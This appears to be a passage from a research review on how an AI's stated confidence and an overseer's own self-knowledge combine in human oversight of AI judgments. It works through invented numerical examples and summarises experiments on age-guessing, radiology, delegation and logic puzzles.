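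Inversions shouldn't occur when the overseer performs at chance and should always defer to the AI. Li and Steyvers illustrate this boundary case with an overseer who is right 1% of the time. But someone who guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, which changes the formula's result. If the AI has an accuracy of 66% and an AUC of 0.99, a pure guesser working with it reaches 73% accuracy. She gains because the AI's least confident answers are right less than 25% of the time. A sensible AI would have chosen another option in those cases. The boundary case holds if the AI's answers are always at least as reliable as a guess.

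### When self-knowledge replaces AI confidence and when it adds to it

To model an overseer whose confidence varies from item to item, Li and Steyvers average the formula over a logit-normal distribution of h. For a calibrated person, a wider distribution means better resolution, but it also pulls the person's average accuracy towards 50%, so widening it doesn't isolate the effect of self-knowledge.

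Two simpler examples, which use invented numbers rather than published results, keep accuracy fixed. Each item has four possible answers. The AI has two confidence levels and uses each on half of the items, as does any overseer with two levels. The AI and the overseers are all calibrated, and an overseer's confidence on an item is unrelated to the AI's.

In the first example, the AI is right on 95% of the items where it is confident and 55% of the rest, or 75% overall. Ana's confidence is always 70%. If she knew only the AI's average, she would accept all its answers and score 75%. When she also sees its confidence on each item, she accepts its answers where it reports 95% and keeps her own where it reports 55%, which raises her accuracy to 82.5%.

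Ben is 95% sure of half of his answers and 45% sure of the rest. If he knows only the AI's average, he keeps the first half, defers to the AI on the others, and scores 85%. Seeing the AI's confidence in each answer doesn't change his choices or his score, because that confidence is never above 95% or below 45%.

In the second example, the overseers are weaker, and the AI is right on 99% of the items it is confident about and 61% of those it is doubtful about, or 80% overall. Eli is right 60% of the time on everything. He should always defer, since even the AI's doubtful answers are slightly better than his, so he scores 80% with or without the signal. Fay is also right 60% of the time, but on 85% of one half and 35% of the other. Without the signal, she keeps her own answers on her stronger half, defers on the rest, and scores 82.5%. With it, she also defers on her stronger half when the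 AI is confident, since 99% beats her 85%, and scores 86%.

So the signal is worth 7.5 points to Ana and nothing to Ben in the first example, and nothing to Eli and 3.5 points to Fay in the second. Self-knowledge replaces the AI's confidence in the first example and makes it more valuable in the second, so economists would call the two kinds of information substitutes in the first case and complements in the second. In *Informational Substitutes*, Chen and Waggoner (2017) define substitutes as signals whose extra value falls as a person learns more of the others, and complements as signals whose extra value rises. The classification depends on the decision as well as the signals. Chen and Waggoner also ask whether any interesting signals are substitutes in every decision problem, and their answer is largely no.

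The AI's confidence is useful only to an overseer whose own confidence lies between the AI's lowest and highest levels, because otherwise it can't change her choice. Ana's 70% lies inside the AI's range of 55% to 95%, while Ben's self-knowledge moves his confidence to the edge of that range or beyond it. Eli's 60% lies just below his AI's range of 61% to 99%, while Fay's self-knowledge raises her confidence into that range on half of her items. Self-knowledge therefore tends to make AI confidence less useful to an overseer who is nearly as accurate as the AI, and more useful to one who is much less accurate.

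The amount of self-knowledge matters as well as the size of the gap. A reviewer who was right on 80% of one half and 60% of the other would gain 5 points from the first AI's confidence, rising from 77.5% to 82.5%. Ana reaches the same final score, so this reviewer's modest self-knowledge adds nothing once the AI's confidence is shown.

An AI that is less accurate but more useful to one overseer can be less useful to another with better self-knowledge. Suppose a second AI is right 78% of the time but always reports "78%". Ana would score 78% with it, so she does better with the first AI, which is less accurate but has some resolution. Ben would score 86.5% with the second AI and 85% with the first, so he should choose the second.

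Complementary information can be much more valuable when the thing to detect is rare, because two signals that are almost worthless separately might be valuable together. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects 0.1% of patients, with a doctor and an AI that each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. A flag from either one alone means a 6.5% chance of disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. If their errors are independent, two flags raise the chance to 83.1%.

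### When both find the same items hard

The worked examples assume that the AI is equally likely to be confident on an item whether or not the overseer is. But badly written code may be hard for both of them. The table repeats the examples, first with exactly the same items easy for the overseer and the AI, and then with each item easy for only one of them. Ana gets the same items right as Ben without knowing which they are, and Eli gets the same items right as Fay. None of the overseers knows about the pattern, so they follow the same rules as before. Each cell gives final accuracy without the AI's confidence, then with it.

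| Easy items for overseer and AI | Ana | Ben | Eli | Fay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 75% → 82.5% | 85% → 85% | 80% → 80% | 82.5% → 86% |
| The same | 75% → 70% | 75% → 75% | 80% → 80% | 73% → 80% |
| Opposite | 75% → 95% | 95% → 95% | 80% → 80% | 92% → 92% |

Ana's result is the most fragile. When the same items are easy for her and the AI, she does 5 points worse with the signal than without it. She keeps her own answer wherever the AI reports 55% because she believes she is right 70% of the time. That is correct on average, but on those items she is right only 45% of the time.

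Ben gains nothing from the signal in any row, so for him self-knowledge still replaces it. The complementary effect is less stable. When the easy items coincide, the signal raises Fay's score by 7 points to 80%, but only by stopping her from overruling the AI where it is almost always right. She could have reached the same score by always deferring. When the easy items are opposite, her own confidence already gives her all the information she needs.

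An overlap like this can make the pair worse than either member. If Ana were right on every item where the AI is confident and on 40% of the others, she would still be right 70% of the time alone, but only 67.5% of the time with the signal. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves a general version for choices between two options. Any fixed rule that turns the calibrated probabilities of two or more agents into a decision will, in some situations, do worse than the least accurate agent, unless it essentially always defers to the same one. The exception is that it's always safe to follow a calibrated agent who is completely certain. Otherwise, a guarantee against doing worse requires either independent predictions or data on how the agents' predictions and the outcomes are related.

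*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) shows that an AI's confidence can be perfectly calibrated overall and still be wrong, or even rank cases in the wrong order, once the overseer's own confidence is taken into account. In such cases, the overseer would sometimes do best to give the AI less weight when it is more confident, which people are unlikely to discover on their own. Calibrating the AI separately at each level of the overseer's confidence would fix the ordering, but someone would first have to record the overseer's confidence.

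The available data suggest that people's confidence partly overlaps with that of AI classifiers. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022), 145 people and five image classifiers labeled noisy photographs. The estimated correlation between a person's underlying confidence scores and a classifier's was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people. Pairing a person with a classifier beat both a pair of people and a pair of classifiers only when the person and the classifier were similarly accurate. The paper's model predicts that a lower correlation would let the mixed pair win across a wider range of accuracy differences. It also predicts that correlation can help when one partner is far better than the other.

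Later work suggests that language models and people also find different items hard. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked neuroscience experts and Llama 2 models to tell real research abstracts from altered ones. The models were slightly more accurate, but adding a human always improved a team of models. When the researchers ignored each member's confidence, the improvement was no longer reliable. In the noisy photograph task, however, ignoring confidence made no difference to teams that included a human.

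These teams don't show what an overseer could do alone, because a statistical rule combined the members' answers using weights learned from earlier items. That is one of the two conditions that Peng and colleagues identify. The researchers also deliberately chose models and test items for which the gap in accuracy was small, so the results are weak evidence about overseers in Fay's position.

People who combine information themselves may also mistakenly treat agreement with the AI as independent confirmation when both rely on the same evidence. Amin and colleagues model a person who averages her own estimate with the AI's as if the two were independent. If she already has less than half of the AI's evidence, its advice always helps. If she has more than half, a weak AI makes her estimate worse, and only a sufficiently capable one improves it. For instance, if her evidence is as strong as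 her prior knowledge and she already has 67% of the AI's evidence, the AI's signal must be at least 68% as precise as her own to help.

### Overseers with poor calibration

Poor calibration can make an AI's confidence signal more valuable. Suppose Cleo, who says "99%" and "90%" where Ben says "95%" and "45%", works with the first AI, and the items she finds easy are again unrelated to the ones it finds easy. If she knows only the AI's average accuracy of 75%, she never defers and scores 70%. If she sees its confidence, she defers on her "90%" answers whenever it reports 95%, and her score rises to 82.5%. The signal is worth 12.5 points to her, more than to Ana and far more than to Ben.

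Underconfidence has a similar effect. A reviewer who sorted items as Ben does but said "70%" and "40%" would accept every answer if she knew only the AI's average accuracy, and would score 75%. If she also saw the AI's confidence, she would score 85%. So Ben's self-knowledge replaces the AI's confidence only because his calibration is good as well as his resolution.

Poor resolution combined with overconfidence is worse. If Ana said she was 97% sure every time, she would ignore the AI whether or not she could see its confidence, and her accuracy would stay at 70%.

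A high signal value can therefore reflect a poor starting point. If Fay said "97%" and "88%" in the second example, the signal would be worth 19.5 points to her, but it would raise her accuracy only from 60% to 79.5%, slightly worse than always deferring. A designer who wants accurate decisions should look at final accuracy, and might do better to correct such an overseer's numbers than to show her the AI's. Cleo would reach 85% with corrected numbers even if she never saw the AI's confidence.

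### An experiment with five AIs

Li and Steyvers tested the effect of an AI's resolution on 110 people recruited online. In each of 100 trials, a participant watched a three-second animation of coloured dots and judged which of four colours was most common. That colour had 150 dots and the others had 100 each. The participant rated their confidence from 0 to 100, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their mind. Each participant worked with one of five AIs, which gave groups of 21 to 23 people.

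The values in the last column of the table come from applying the published formula to each group's unaided accuracy, treated as a constant level of confidence. Li and Steyvers do not report these values.

| AI accuracy | AI's AUC | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Formula with flat confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
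| 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Among the four AIs with the same accuracy, people did better when the AI's resolution was higher, and the trend was statistically clear. The first group's AI gave confidence ratings that carried no information, so that group is a rough baseline for the value of the signal. Compared with that baseline, the signal added about 2, 6 and 11 points in the next three groups. The baseline is only rough because the first group saw uninformative ratings rather than none, and a few participants may have followed them.

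The fifth AI was right only 55% of the time, but people who used it did significantly better than those who used the more accurate AIs with an AUC of 0.50, 0.76 or 0.89.

Participants came within about 4 points of the formula in every group. This comparison is generous to them because the formula assumes a flat overseer, who has no self-knowledge. People with any resolution of their own could have scored higher by using it, so they probably left more of the signal's value unused than the table suggests.

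The AIs with an AUC of 0.99 are unrealistic for this task. An AI that judged the probabilities of the four colours well and chose the most likely one would be right at least 25% of the time, even on its least confident answers. This limits its AUC to about 0.91 at an accuracy of 66% and about 0.86 at 55%. To reach 0.99, an AI would have to give low confidence to nearly all its errors without using the same information to choose a better answer. For oversight of multiple-choice judgments, the 6-point gain at an AUC of 0.89 is probably a better guide than the 11-point gain. Open-ended answers have no such minimum accuracy, because an AI may know that its answer is poor without having a better one. Inversions can also occur within these limits, as Ana's choice between two AIs shows.

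Unlike most overseers, the participants saw the right answer after every trial, so they had 100 chances to learn how far to trust the AI's confidence scores.

The experiment shows that people can use an AI's self-knowledge, but not how much their own self-knowledge contributes. Participants rated their confidence in every trial, yet the main analyses relate final accuracy only to the AI's resolution and to whether the participant's first answer was right. Li and Steyvers examine the human side more closely in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They use image data to compare people whose confidence differs in resolution, although a statistical rule makes the final choice rather than the person.

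## Experiments on who gains from AI advice

The formulas for joint accuracy assume that overseers follow the best rule for using an AI's confidence, but real people often don't. To see who benefits in practice, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) asked 732 people recruited online to judge ages from photographs (*The ABC’s of Who Benefits from Working with AI*). A version since published in *Management Science* reports the same main findings.

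Each participant saw 160 faces and moved a slider to give the probability that the person was over 21. Half of the people pictured were 16 to 19 and half were 23 to 26. For 493 of the participants, an AI's estimate appeared next to half of the faces. This estimate was also a percentage, so a single number showed both the AI's answer and its confidence. The researchers told these participants that the AI was calibrated, and that it was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best. The other 239 participants never saw the AI, and nobody got feedback between faces.

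Each participant's baseline skill and calibration came from the 80 faces they judged without AI. Skill was the share of faces for which they put the slider on the correct side of 50%. Confidence was the probability they gave to their chosen answer, so someone who answered 20% was 80% confident that the person was under 21. Calibration was the absolute value of net confidence, and smaller values were better.

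People working alone were right 65.5% of the time, and the AI raised this by 6.9 percentage points on average. Less skilled people gained more. Among people of equal skill, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about 1.4 points more, a fifth of the average gain. The table shows the gains that the published coefficients imply for people one standard deviation above or below average on each trait.

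| | Well calibrated | Poorly calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Low skill | 9.7 points | 7.0 points |
| High skill | 5.4 points | 2.7 points |

Most of the assisted participants (68%) would have done even better by copying the AI. It was right on about 76% of the faces, which put it in the top 6% of people working alone.

The gains in this experiment include the value of the AI's answers as well as its confidence. Measured this way, Ben gains 15 points from the first AI in the worked examples and Cleo gains 12.5, although the confidence signal alone was worth more to Cleo. So well-calibrated people can gain more from an AI overall even when its confidence signal is worth more to some poorly calibrated people.

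The researchers also estimated how calibration affects inequality in accuracy. The gap between people at the 75th and 25th percentiles was 5.8 points without AI and 3.9 with it. They calculate that the gap with AI would shrink to 2.3 points if everyone were perfectly calibrated, because the least skilled people also tend to be the worst calibrated. This assumes that better calibration causes the larger gains from AI. But the researchers could only assign the AI at random, not calibration. A careless participant might be inaccurate, badly calibrated and inattentive to the AI, and would look like someone who gained little because of poor self-knowledge.

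### Overconfidence, underconfidence and the AI's errors

Overconfident people should tend to keep their own answer when the AI is right, while underconfident people should tend to give up a correct answer when the AI is wrong. In the study's online appendix, Caplin and colleagues tested this by separating the AI's correct and incorrect judgments. Where the AI was right, each standard deviation of extra confidence relative to accuracy reduced the gain from AI by 2.5 points. Where it was wrong, which was only about a quarter of the faces, extra confidence seemed to reduce the harm from AI by 1.9 points, but this estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

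In the same analysis, people were right on 53% of the faces that the AI got wrong when they worked without it, but on only about 36% when they saw its estimate. On the faces the AI got right, seeing its estimate raised their accuracy from 70% to about 84%. The AI therefore made people more accurate overall but worse at catching its mistakes, so an oversight protocol meant to catch mistakes could fail even as its average accuracy rose.

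It's also hard to tell whether the well-calibrated participants gained because they knew themselves better or because they were less confident. About 80% of people working alone were overconfident, and the average overconfidence across the whole group was 10.6 points. If two overconfident people are equally accurate, the better-calibrated one is by definition less confident. Lower confidence makes people more willing to follow the AI, which was usually a good idea here because the AI was better than nearly all of them.

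The size of the effects fits this simpler explanation. When the two results above are weighted by how often the AI was right, one standard deviation less confidence corresponds to a gain of about 1.5 points, almost the same as for one standard deviation better calibration. Data from underconfident people could separate the two explanations, since better calibration would make them more confident, but there were too few of them for a useful test. With an AI that was worse than most participants, lower confidence would probably have hurt, and the advantage of calibration would have had to come from self-knowledge alone.

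### Checks for measurement error

Eighty faces give only a rough measure of someone's skill. If calibration is related to the part of skill that the measure misses, the estimated effect of calibration could actually be an effect of skill. Caplin and colleagues reply that, if this were so, calibration should also have predicted accuracy among people who never saw the AI. It hardly did, with an estimate of 0.2 points and a standard error of 0.4.

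They also split the 80 faces at random into two sets of 40, 10,000 times, and used the scores from one set to correct for noise in the scores from the other. The estimated benefit of calibration rose from 1.35 to 1.84 points, and was less precise but still statistically significant. The main result also held when they replaced accuracy with an AUC for telling the two age groups apart, and calibration with an estimate of how far each person's probabilities were too extreme or too cautious.

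These checks make it unlikely that noise alone produced the finding, but the correction makes calibration look less important relative to skill. After the correction, one standard deviation of skill is worth 6.4 points of final accuracy to someone with the AI, and one standard deviation of calibration is worth 1.9. Skill therefore probably remains the better guide to who will be most accurate, even though less skilled people improve more. Without the correction, the figures are 1.8 for skill and 1.5 for calibration, which could lead an employer to think that self-knowledge is nearly as valuable as skill once everyone has an AI. For someone working alone, the uncorrected figures are 4.0 and 0.2.

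### The same test on radiologists

In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026), one of Caplin's co-authors, applied the same measures to data from an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 patients with and without AI. The AI helped much less here, raising average accuracy from 90.1% to 90.6%.

Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better improved by an extra 0.49 points. This is about as large as the average improvement, and it suggests that the pattern may extend to experts. But without controlling for accuracy, Martin found no association between calibration and improvement. Better-calibrated radiologists also tended to be more accurate (the coefficients imply a correlation of about 0.7), and more accurate radiologists had less to gain, so the two associations cancelled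 out. A hospital that picked radiologists for AI assistance by calibration alone would not have seen larger gains.

The finding is also fragile. Martin reports 15 variations on the main analysis, such as using only some of the experimental designs or weighting the radiologists equally. The association was in the expected direction in all 15 but was not significant at the 5% level in nine, partly because several used smaller samples. One of the nine used a calibration measure that compares probabilities with outcomes within ten bands, so it detects errors that would cancel out in an average. Martin did not preregister the analysis.

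Another variation replaced calibration with confidence relative to accuracy. Less confident radiologists improved more, by 0.34 points per standard deviation, but this was not statistically significant. The estimate for calibration is somewhat larger, which could mean that self-knowledge matters beyond low confidence, but the two estimates are too close and too imprecise to establish this.

Accuracy in this study also means agreement with a panel of five expert radiologists. A participant who spotted something the panel missed would look both inaccurate and overconfident. This problem did not arise with the ages in the photographs.

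### Does resolution help too?

Neither study shows whether resolution matters, because their main measure would give Ana and Ben the same perfect score. The results are therefore not evidence for or against the claim that people with a higher meta-d' or M-ratio gain more from AI.

To study resolution, Li and Steyvers reused the noisy photograph data, in which 145 people each labeled 200 images and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. They paired each person with 20 versions of AI image classifiers. Their paper also gives the number of people as 200, which would make 4,000 pairs, but the dataset's 28,997 labels fit 145 people, which makes 2,900 pairs.

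The people in these pairs never saw the AI's answers. For each pair, a program calculated how often the person and the AI had each been right at each confidence level. It then took each answer from whichever of the two was more likely to be right. Among people of equal accuracy, those whose confidence had a higher AUC formed more accurate pairs with the AI. The coefficient for the person's AUC was 0.06, against 0.07 for the AI's, so a higher AUC seemed about equally useful in either one. If AUC and accuracy both run from 0 to 1, raising a person's AUC from 0.7 to 0.8 would add about 0.6 percentage points to the pair's accuracy.

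This modest benefit came under favourable conditions. The program corrected everyone's calibration, as a designer might do for Cleo, and always applied the best rule. It also estimated each person's accuracy levels from the same 200 photographs on which it was tested, which slightly inflates the results. Someone deciding without the program would have to notice their own doubt, compare it with the AI's confidence, and act on the comparison. The analysis shows that people's confidence contains useful information, but it doesn't show whether they would use that information themselves.

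The moving-dots experiment by Zonca and colleagues comes closer, because real people combined the advice themselves. A few other studies have used meta-d' methods to measure people's self-knowledge and then given them AI advice.

In *Know Thyself*, Taudien, Walzner and colleagues (2024) measured metacognitive efficiency, which the M-ratio is designed to capture, in 51 people who received AI advice. Participants who were better at the task needed higher metacognitive efficiency to improve with the advice than those who were worse at it. This makes sense in theory, because someone much weaker than an AI can improve just by following it, while someone almost as good has to judge correctly when to follow it. But the study was exploratory, and with 51 people, a finding about how two traits interact could easily be due to chance.

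The clearest null result comes from Chiu's (2026) master's thesis, *The reciprocal influence of human and AI metacognition in human–AI collaboration*. Chiu estimated the M-ratios of 65 people on a dot-judging task and divided them into a high and a low group. The participants then worked with an AI on a Chinese version of Connections, a puzzle in which players sort words into groups. For some participants, the AI expressed its confidence and uncertainty and admitted that it might be wrong. These participants found more correct word groups and submitted fewer wrong ones. But participants with high M-ratios were no more accurate than those with low ones, and pairing the high group with the AI that expressed uncertainty did not necessarily give the best performance.

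The two groups behaved differently. People with high M-ratios more often criticised the AI's suggestions and rejected its proposed groupings. People with low M-ratios tended to let the AI lead or to ask it for specific words when it gave no sign of its uncertainty. So self-knowledge may have changed how people supervised the AI without changing their scores. For example, on puzzles where the AI's suggestions were usually good, checking them more closely would have caught few errors.

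The null result is also only weak evidence that there is no effect. With about 32 people in each group, a study can reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.7 standard deviations or more, which would be very large for a trait like this. Chiu also measured metacognition with a dot task but tested its benefit on a word task. If metacognition is partly specific to a domain, a person's M-ratio for dots may not predict well how accurately they judge their own knowledge of words.

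A study of medical diagnosis is better designed to find an effect. In *Metacognitions in AI-augmented decision-making*, Jussupow describes an experiment in which 117 medical students and doctors rated their confidence in 150 diagnoses from CT scans, in one round without AI and two rounds with it. The round without AI lets the researchers measure self-knowledge on the same kind of task before the AI appears. Jussupow expects people with better metacognition to perform better with AI and to rely on it more selectively. These are predictions from a conference abstract written before the analysis, not findings. The plan doesn't settle which measure of metacognition to use, and trying several would raise the chance of a false positive unless the final analysis corrects for it.

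### Experiments that change self-knowledge

People with good self-knowledge may differ from others in many other ways, so a stronger test would change someone's self-knowledge and see whether their use of AI improves. Experiments on delegation, in which people decide before seeing the AI's answer whether to hand it a case, come close to this.

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* that people are poor judges of what they know. In an earlier version of that paper, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, they report that people and an AI together outperformed the AI alone only when the AI decided which items to pass to people. When people made that choice, they chose badly, even though they tried to follow a strategy the researchers had given them and showed no particular dislike of the AI.

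*Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments on whether explanations of an AI's reasoning can improve such choices. In the first, 149 German estate agents had to predict the listing prices of four apartments. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 10% of the real price. Half of the agents first saw charts of how features such as living space and year of construction affected the AI's predictions. None of them learned how accurate the AI was.

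Agents without the charts expected to get 54% of the prices right and got 11%. Agents with the charts expected 44% and got 14%, not a significant improvement in skill. The charts reduced overconfidence from 43 points to 29, mainly by lowering confidence. Agents with the charts also delegated more often, in 54% of cases rather than 41%. The average error across all cases fell from about €335,000 to €184,000.

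Delegating more would have reduced errors even if the agents had chosen cases at random, since the AI was far more accurate. But the agents' errors on the apartments they kept also fell, from about €478,000 to €290,000, which suggests that they became better at choosing which ones to delegate. To check that they hadn't just learned to predict prices from the charts, the researchers made them decide about one of the four apartments before seeing any details. When agents kept those apartments, the charts had no effect on their errors.

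The improvement in choosing may have been fairly crude. The extra delegation was concentrated in Munich and Berlin, and errors in euros can be larger in expensive cities. An agent who learned only to avoid those cities could have lowered the average error considerably without getting better at judging individual apartments.

Always delegating would have beaten both groups, with an average error of about €114,000. Perfect choices about when to delegate would have reduced the error only to about €92,000. Most of the available gain therefore came from recognising that the AI was better in general, rather than from identifying the apartments where it was worse.

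In the second experiment, the people and the AI were more evenly matched. People working in finance and insurance judged whether 30 borrowers had repaid their loans, and the researchers analysed responses from the 152 of 200 recruits who had paid attention. Explanations reduced overconfidence from 11.8 points to 4.2. Delegation rose from 53.5% to 59.1% of cases, and accuracy rose from 63.2% to 66.0%.

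This experiment also measured something like resolution. The researchers used a separate group's results to sort the loans into easier ones, which that group had judged correctly 80.5% of the time, and harder ones, which it had judged correctly 46.2% of the time. Participants were 2.3 points more confident on the easier loans than on the harder ones when they saw no explanations, and 5.2 points more confident when they did. Their confidence had become a better guide to difficulty, but it still reflected little of the 34-point difference in accuracy. They had also become more underconfident on the easier loans, where their own judgment was good. Because the sorting relied on other people's results, this comparison doesn't measure whether participants knew which of their own answers were wrong.

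Participants changed their confidence mostly when they thought the AI's reasoning differed from their own, and hardly at all when they saw a close match. Their beliefs about the AI's accuracy stayed about the same, so the explanations seem to have affected how they judged themselves more than how they judged the AI.

The two experiments give good evidence that explanations can reduce overconfidence and improve delegation, because the researchers assigned the explanations at random. The evidence that delegation improved because overconfidence fell is weaker. In the first experiment, better calibration accounted for an estimated 23% of the extra delegation and 38% of the fall in errors on the apartments that agents kept, with a range of uncertainty for the second figure of 21% to 133%. The charts also increased trust in the AI, which accounted for another 31% of the extra delegation, but not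 for its better targeting.

### How far these tasks are from oversight

None of these experiments tested an AI that overstated its confidence. Caplin and colleagues chose their final 160 faces partly so that the AI's confidence would be well calibrated, and then told participants that it was. An overseer who lowers her own confidence and follows such an AI more often will usually benefit, but the same habit could be harmful if the AI were overconfident.

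The researchers could score nearly every answer against a known age, price or repayment. As in the dot task, participants could see the relevant evidence. An overseer who can't judge the most important parts of a long proof may misjudge how well she is doing in ways that age guessing doesn't reveal.

In most of the tasks, the AI was not much more accurate than the people. In the face task, it was about 11 points more accurate than the average person working alone, and in the loan task, people and the AI were each right less than 70% of the time. The AI was far ahead only in the apartment task, which is perhaps the closest to scalable oversight in this respect.

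The tasks were also short. The estate agents finished in about 12 minutes, the age judges in 35 and the finance workers in 47. Over longer periods, people's reliance on AI can change a lot. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have learned when the AI was reliable, or they may have started checking it less carefully. Patient mortality did not change, but that doesn't show which explanation is right. Some radiologists still rejected half of the flagged clots while others accepted almost all of them. The study did not measure their self-knowledge, so it can't show whether that explains the difference.

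## Judging oneself and judging the AI are different skills

The radiologists who rejected half of the AI's flagged clots may have been more confident in themselves than those who accepted nearly all of them, or less confident in the AI. Neither rejection rates nor a single score for "metacognitive skill" can distinguish these explanations. To use a confidence signal well, an overseer has to know her own chance of being right, know how reliable the AI's stated confidence is, and use both to decide. She can be good at one of these and bad at the others.

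Ben can judge himself, since he knows which half of the items he gets 95% right and which half 45%. Suppose he gets a new AI that says "99%" on half of its answers and "90%" on the rest, but is right on only 65% of the first group and 35% of the second. Its confidence is again unrelated to his. If he believes its numbers, he defers to it wherever he is unsure, and also wherever he is 95% sure and the AI says "99%". His accuracy falls from the 70% he would score alone to 65%, even though he judges himself accurately. If he knew how often the AI was right at each confidence level, he would defer only where he is unsure and the AI says "99%", and he would score 75%.

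He could still go wrong when combining the two. If he understood the AI perfectly but followed it whenever it was more likely to be right than wrong, he would swap some of his own 95% answers for its 65% ones and score 67.5%.

### Self-monitoring and system-monitoring

The names for the first two abilities come from a study of physicians, *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?* by Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues. Self-monitoring is a person's assessment of how well they are doing a task, and system-monitoring is their assessment of how well the system is doing it. Either assessment can rest on a general belief, such as "I'm not an expert" or "these systems are very accurate", or on checking the reasoning in the case at hand.

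In the main experiment, 47 medical students and first-year doctors thought aloud while deciding whether three patients had COPD, a chronic lung disease. They diagnosed the first patient from a CT scan alone. For the other two, they also saw a table of lung measurements and an AI's recommendation, which was right for one patient and wrong for the other. The researchers had scripted the recommendations but told participants that the AI was 90% accurate. The scan and the measurements always pointed to the correct diagnosis.

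Participants were right 77% of the time without the AI, 90% of the time with correct advice and 55% of the time with incorrect advice. Of the 44 who noticed the incorrect advice, 36 started with a correct diagnosis but only 24 ended with one, so at least 12 gave up a correct answer.

Knowing exactly how accurate they were would not have protected the physicians from the AI's wrong answers. Suppose a physician knew that she was right 77% of the time and believed that the AI was right 90% of the time, with errors independent of hers. She would calculate that the AI had a 73% chance of being correct when they disagreed, and she would follow it. But the AI was right only half the time, so the actual chance was 23%. Her reasoning would be sound but her belief about the AI would be false, and her best protection was to look at the scan again.

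One participant correctly concluded that the patient had COPD, then saw that the AI disagreed. She said she was trying to judge how accurate she and the tool each were. She decided that a non-expert should trust the tool, and changed her answer without rechecking the data. She had monitored both herself and the system, but only by comparing her general beliefs about each.

Another participant correctly rejected the AI's advice for a mistaken reason. She found a lung density value that she thought had misled the AI, but the advice was scripted and the value was consistent with the correct diagnosis. Participants who explained the AI's advice away like this were about as confident as those who weighed both sides. An overseer's feeling that she understands an AI's mistakes is therefore weak evidence that she does, and explaining advice away could also lead her to dismiss advice that is correct.

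Jussupow and colleagues conclude that only physicians who re-examined both their own reasoning and the AI's dealt well with both correct and incorrect advice. That conclusion follows partly from how the researchers defined their categories. A physician they classed as "favoring the AI" followed its advice by definition, so she was wrong whenever it was. The transcripts do show people engaging in one kind of monitoring without the other, but not how strongly the two abilities are correlated, because nobody measured the participants' calibration or resolution.

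### How people read an AI's confidence

Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, tested whether people who are good at judging their own performance are also good at judging others' confidence. In the first of seven experiments, 113 people chose which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern and rated their confidence, so that the researchers could measure their metacognitive efficiency. They then watched another person and a robot do the same task and guessed how confident each was in every choice.

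The researchers expected the two skills to go together, but the correlation was −0.06. Given the sample size, a correlation above about 0.13 is unlikely. However, measures of metacognition are noisy, and noise makes a real relationship look weaker. The measure of reading others was also narrow, capturing only whether participants expected other people to be more confident on easy items when those people were right but not when they were wrong. Judging how much to trust an AI's stated confidence of 85% may be another skill.

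People rated the robot as more confident than the person, with averages of 54 and 46 out of 100, although the researchers generated both sets of behaviour by the same rules. The gap remained when the only difference was the label "computer algorithm". A smaller gap appeared in a quiz about countries' populations, but there was no overall gap when the task was to recognise emotions in faces. In another experiment, participants could change their answer after seeing advice that disagreed with it. Their odds of switching were about four times as high when the advice came from an algorithm as when it came from a person, though both advisers were equally accurate.

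Reputation seems to explain part of this. In the last experiment, participants watched one algorithm get 79% of its answers right and another get 54%. Both then got 65% right, but participants still thought the first was slightly more confident (59 versus 55). An overseer whose AI has done well on easy work might likewise read too much certainty into its answers on harder work.

People also took fast answers as a sign of confidence. This is sensible when judging other people, but a language model's speed depends largely on the length of its answer and the hardware it runs on, so this cue could easily mislead an overseer.

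These agents never displayed their confidence, so participants had to infer it. Showing confidence removes that guesswork, but people may then believe it too readily. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered a puzzle, saw an AI's answer labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The AI was scripted to be right on ten of the puzzles.

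The researchers called the AI's confidence well calibrated when it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. On the eight well-calibrated puzzles, seeing the AI's answer raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points. On the other seven, where the AI was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence, it raised accuracy by only 2 points, too little to distinguish from no change.

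This is an unusual use of "calibrated". In the ordinary sense, even a well-calibrated AI can make some confident errors, but Fregosi and colleagues would count each of those as miscalibrated. They compare a label that perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones with a label that does the reverse. Most real confidence signals fall in between, so the 18-point difference is probably larger than an overseer would see from recalibrating a real AI.

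The misleading labels did harm in two ways. When the AI was right but reported low confidence, participants who had started with a wrong answer kept it more often than they took the advice. When the AI was wrong, participants who had started with the right answer were more likely to give it up if the AI reported high confidence, although they still kept it more often than not.

Of the 15 puzzles with a high or low confidence label, the label was accurate on eight and misleading on seven. A participant who had judged this AI well would have ignored its labels. Their unreliability was hard to discover, because people in a pilot study solved only about 26% of the puzzles without help. On a four-point scale, participants rated the AI's usefulness at 2.48 when it reported high confidence and 1.87 when it reported low confidence. The label's accuracy made much less difference to the ratings (2.21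 when accurate, 2.09 when misleading).

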